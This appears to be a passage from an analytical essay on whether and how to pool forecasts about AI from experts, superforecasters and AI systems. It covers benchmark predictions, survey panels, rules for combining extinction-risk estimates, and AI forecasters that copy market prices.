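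Scoring the panel on this subject will be tricky. In summer 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem. Dan Mayland's low forecast for 2027, described earlier, relied on the long wait before the awarding institute recognises a solution. If the question resolves on that recognition, a forecaster who read the rules could score better than an expert who judged the mathematics more accurately.

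One of the panel's subjects was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with theirs. Superforecasters were the specialists on this subject, and they gave the earliest date of any group, 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems had probably drawn level but not clearly pulled ahead. If AI overtakes superforecasters before 2028, their date will have been the closest of any group's.

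### Forecasters who follow AI closely

Some people who follow AI closely have done much better than the panels on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be by the end of that year. Most had found the survey through a newsletter and posts on X about AI. Almost three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

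| | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

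(OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting levels while the survey was open, to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-Bench Verified, which made those forecasts easier for anyone who answered late.)

This crowd expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On this question at least, a group of mostly junior people who had chosen to answer a survey about AI progress did better than a carefully recruited panel of experts and superforecasters, even though the panel had more recent information.

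They did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They predicted only half of the growth in revenue, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. The survey had no separate superforecaster group, but two of its best performers had both forecasting experience and knowledge of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th.

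A few forecasters have even overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

Combining forecasts like those in *AI 2027* with a more cautious group's could work well, because the two would often err in opposite directions. If a benchmark score rises by 30 points in a year, forecasters who expected progress to be a third faster will have predicted 40, and averaging that with a cautious group's 20 gives 30. On revenue, however, averaging in a more cautious forecast would have made the error larger, because *AI 2027* was already too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion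 a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

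## Whether the conditions for a gain from pooling hold for AI questions

The average of two groups' forecasts is more accurate than either group's own when the groups are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, ideally in opposite directions. On AI questions, experts and superforecasters have been close enough in accuracy for averaging to help, but they have usually missed in the same direction. On many questions, their forecasts are now so similar that the average hardly differs from either one.

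### How far apart the groups are now

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers the best measure of the gap. In its first three surveys, in 2025, the two groups' forecasts about the pace of AI progress were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time, as Murphy and colleagues report. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of the forecasts and more in 4%. (With only about 60 superforecasters, the tests could have missed modest differences.)

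The groups have since moved closer together. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The two groups' probabilities for levels 8, 9 and 10 now differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. Averaging two forecasts this close together can improve a Brier score by at most 0.00016.

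The same survey, published in June 2026, asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Averaging the two dates equally would move each by a year and a half, while the experts' middle range runs from 2039 to 2065. Because the dates assume the milestone arrives this century, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

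These are some of the panel's unresolved forecasts. The last column gives the outcomes for which the equal average would be closer than either group:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Equal average | Average is closest if the outcome is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 14% | 11% to 17% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 35% | 30% to 40% |
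| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 7% | 6% | 6.5% | 6.25% to 6.75% |
| Year most of the panel agrees AI outperforms top professionals | 2050 | 2047 | 2048.5 | 2048 or 2049 |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts could matter for driverless taxis and drugs, but it would make little difference for electricity and the capability milestone, where the forecasts are nearly the same.

### Does agreement mean the groups are right?

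Suppose each group's error has two parts, a shared part s and a private part, e₁ for the experts and e₂ for the superforecasters. The average misses by

s + (e₁ + e₂)/2,

while the gap between the two forecasts is e₁ − e₂. The shared part stays in the average at full size and drops out of the gap. Both groups' dates for the capability milestone could therefore be 20 years too late, or 20 years too early, and still be only three years apart.

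The panel's forecasts show evidence of shared error. In summer 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030, and LEAP reports that superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar answers. The median expert also expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. As described earlier, AI had passed both milestones by September 2026.

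A survey can introduce an error that everyone shares. Murphy and colleagues gave panelists background data with each question, including an estimate that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours. A later version of the source paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Most forecasters predicted 4% for the end of 2025, which implied that usage would double. Their starting point was probably too low, and they expected too much growth from it, since doubling 4.1% would have given 8.2%, well above the actual 5.7%. Todd counts the 4% forecast as another case of underestimating AI, but at least part of the underestimate may come from the 2% figure that both groups saw.

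The groups' medians match, but individual experts disagree widely. The match therefore doesn't reflect knowledge drawn from evidence so clear that everyone reads it the same way. On whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a chance of 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. Professional background explains little of this disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed significantly in only 7.8% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

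The two groups look more like samples from one population of opinions than like groups that independently found the same answer. If so, mixing them has about the same effect as recruiting more people from either group.

### Who knows what about benchmarks, adoption and policy

AI researchers should have an advantage on technical benchmarks, because they know which methods are working and what companies are trying to improve. In the 2022 tournament, their forecasts of benchmark results were closer than superforecasters', though both groups' forecasts were too low. But superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than experts do. In spring 2026, superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years before the experts'. Someone who had learned from the 2022 results to move away from superforecasters' forecasts and toward faster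 progress could not do both on this question.

On benchmark questions, adding a group that expects progress too soon would help a panel that is too cautious more than adding a second overly cautious group. Todd found that leaders of AI companies were almost the only people who expected too much, and only by a little. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. They have an obvious financial interest in optimism, but they also see models before the public does. Averaging in their forecasts, or stretching their timelines by a fixed factor, could offset the panel's caution for as long as both biases last.

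Adoption depends on more than what AI can do. Experts with high forecasts for driverless taxis noted that Waymo, the largest US operator, was more than doubling every year. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Dan Mayland compared AI progress to charging a battery that will discharge more slowly, because companies have to go from city to city "dealing with regulation after regulation". Both points are sound, but the first supports a higher forecast and the second a lower one. On this type of question, an average of the two groups' forecasts has a decent chance of being more accurate than either group's alone.

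The panel's specialists, however, work on AI rather than on taxis or medicine. An AI researcher forecasting drug sales in 2040 has to estimate how long clinical trials and approval will take, and may know no more about that than a superforecaster does. It is therefore hard to interpret the gap between the superforecasters' 45% and the experts' 25% as a disagreement between generalists and people who know the subject. Adding people who have taken drugs through approval would probably bring in more new information than combining the panel's existing groups.

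Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Pooling the two groups' forecasts doesn't improve accuracy when both are right.

Policy questions, such as whether a legislature will require safety tests for new models by a certain date, resemble those in the geopolitical tournaments, where trained forecasters have their strongest record. Base rates for how often bills become law are easy to find, and policy specialists may know which committee will block a bill. The panel includes 119 policy specialists, but none of the 14 questions on which Murphy and colleagues compared the groups' expectations of progress is about whether a government will pass a law. The case for pooling on AI policy therefore depends on the geopolitical evidence, which also doesn't include a test of a mixed pool of specialists and superforecasters.

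### Too few results to set weights

For most quantities, panelists give a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome. For driverless taxis in 2030, the median expert's range is 8% to 35% and the median superforecaster's is 4% to 20%. If both groups proved well calibrated, an organizer could extremize their pooled forecast with some confidence, but too few questions have resolved to check their calibration. Many of the questions also depend on the overall pace of AI progress, so a panel that underestimates that pace will be wrong about most of them together.

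It would take even longer to learn how much weight to give each group. Suppose the groups' forecasts typically differ by 3 percentage points, the ideal weights are 70% and 30%, and the best possible pool has a Brier score of 0.15. By the formula given earlier, estimated weights would beat equal weights only after about 4,200 resolved questions. The panel asks five or six questions a month, so reaching that number would take about 20 years, even if each question had three resolution dates and every date counted as an independent result.

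A forecast of what would happen under some condition can't be scored if that condition never occurs, so nobody can find out who was right. METR (2025), for example, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions.

Equal weights are therefore the sensible default for AI questions. The choice is easy for most near-term questions, where the groups differ so little that better weights would barely change the forecast, but it is much harder for the question of catastrophe by 2100.

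### Combining 3% and 0.38%

In the 2022 tournament, AI was the risk on which experts and superforecasters were furthest apart in percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert on AI gave it a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The combined forecast depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Combined chance of extinction |
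|---|---|
| Mean | 1.69% |
| Median of the two numbers | 1.69% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.07% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a factor of 2 | 0.012% |

The median of two numbers is halfway between them, so it equals the mean, which is 1.69% here. Dividing each probability by its complement gives odds of 0.0309 and 0.0038. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.07%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result. The difference between 1.69% and 1.07% is larger than the superforecasters' forecast itself.

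Each rule makes sense under different assumptions. The mean is appropriate if you think exactly one group has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that group. The geometric mean fits better if you think both groups are estimating the same odds with errors that multiply, so that an estimate three times too high cancels one three times too low. Extremizing assumes that each group has separate evidence that extinction is less likely than some base rate. Nobody has a base rate for extinction by AI, and extremizing by a factor of 2 implicitly uses 50%. This pushes the combined chance down to about 1 in 8,500, even though both groups think the risk is worth worrying about.

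A median of all the participants would also depend on how many people from each group took part. If the groups' forecasts didn't overlap, the median of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters would be an expert's forecast. Swapping the group sizes would make it a superforecaster's, which could be several times lower.

The wording of the question may matter more than these conditions. One reader of the tournament report pointed out that when members of the public gave odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower. An institute staff member replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But if asking for percentages did inflate both groups' answers, any average of them would be inflated too.

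Short-run results can't show which rule is best here, because accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of catastrophe. Publishing both groups' numbers is more informative than hiding the disagreement in an average. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes a similar case in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says the two groups "might both be wrong", but that people can at least see where they are starting from.

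### Should AI experts count for more?

The best argument for giving AI experts extra weight is that they predicted progress on AI benchmarks better than superforecasters, who expected it to come later. Any forecast of catastrophe depends partly on how capable AI will become. Experts may also understand AI failures that have no close historical precedent, where base rates are least useful.

But someone who is right about AI capabilities can still be wrong about extinction, which also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher chances of an AI catastrophe also tended to give higher chances of catastrophes from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A general tendency to expect disasters, or to take arguments for them seriously, would explain that pattern, but knowledge of machine learning wouldn't.

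The experts were also self-selected. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people consider AI a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who study extinction risks often chose the field because they already thought the risks were high. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months on an unusual tournament would also be more open than most to unusual ideas. The commenter had no personality data, but many experts dropped out, which fits the idea that taking part was an odd choice for them.

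Self-selection seems to have influenced the newer panel's forecasts less. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, but giving this group less weight did not meaningfully change the overall results. However, reweighting can correct only for traits that researchers have measured. Employees of leading AI companies, who have the most inside knowledge and the most money at stake, were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of invitees.

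Experts and superforecasters have stakes that could bias their forecasts in different directions. Company employees may benefit if investors expect rapid progress, while safety researchers may find it easier to raise funds if people expect danger. Superforecasters have reputations built on base rates and caution. Other evidence about whose forecasts deserve more weight is also mixed. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower chances of catastrophe, but one commenter noted that several forecasters with outstanding records on ordinary questions give higher chances of AI catastrophe than the typical superforecaster.

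Giving AI experts some extra weight is defensible on benchmark questions, where they have a short record of being more accurate than trained forecasters. No comparable record justifies extra weight on questions about extinction.

### AI systems as a third member

AI systems can now be members of a forecasting pool as well as its subject. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, found that leading models did about as well as a median of public forecasts and significantly worse than superforecasters. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of the best systems from that of superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

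Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters' scores come from a single round in July 2024. Since AI systems answer newer questions, the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also argues that questions about World Cup goals or the warmest July are unlike the ones decision-makers ask, and that AI systems may be copying market prices. In one earlier case, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

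A contest on Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. AI systems and trained forecasters therefore now appear to meet the condition of similar accuracy, at least on short-term questions.

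The copying objection matters more for pooling, because an AI system that repeats the market price can match good forecasters without adding anything to a pool that already includes the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analyzed 527 entries on ForecastBench and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored about 68 when given an earlier market price and 51.5 without it, so nearly all their skill on these questions came from the crowd's price.

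Of the entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters had the best case for having beaten the market, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's. Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entries at once, but others had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the tests. The superforecasters had seen the market price too, and some mentioned it in their explanations. Both sets of forecasts may therefore contain information that the market price lacks. We can't tell whether it is the same information, because the system and the superforecasters never answered the same questions.

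The most direct evidence that adding AI can help comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than the market consensus on a harder set of questions. A combination of the system's forecasts and the consensus was more accurate than the consensus alone. Bates and Granger described this pattern, in which a weaker forecast still contains some independent information. However, the humans in this case were traders, not a panel of experts and superforecasters.

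Adding AI systems indiscriminately is a bad idea. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 systems finished about 12 points behind the professionals, while a team of the ten best almost matched them. If AI systems make much the same errors as people, even a good one adds little. Suppose experts, superforecasters and an AI system are equally accurate. If every pair's errors have a correlation of 0.9, adding the AI system to an average of the other two cuts squared error by about 2%, compared with 8% at a correlation of 0.6.

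Errors by AI systems and human forecasters are likely to be highly correlated on questions about AI. AI systems learn from text that experts and forecasters wrote, and search the same news. Human forecasters also increasingly use AI. Good Judgment, for example, uses it for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports. If superforecasters consult a model before answering, and an organizer then adds that model's forecast to the pool, the model's errors count twice.

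AI systems that match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions also may not match them on questions about AI in 2050 or 2100. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI systems equal to or better than the best humans on traditional questions, but thinks researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to other kinds, such as how one event would change the chance of another. An AI system's estimate of extinction risk may largely summarize the published estimates it would be averaged with.

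The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. If current AI systems answer the same questions, anyone with the data can score the superforecasters, the best AI system and the average of the two. Metaculus could run the same comparison now because it already has forecasts from its professionals and AI systems on the same questions. Either project could also compare both groups with AI experts if it included questions about AI and asked the experts to answer them.
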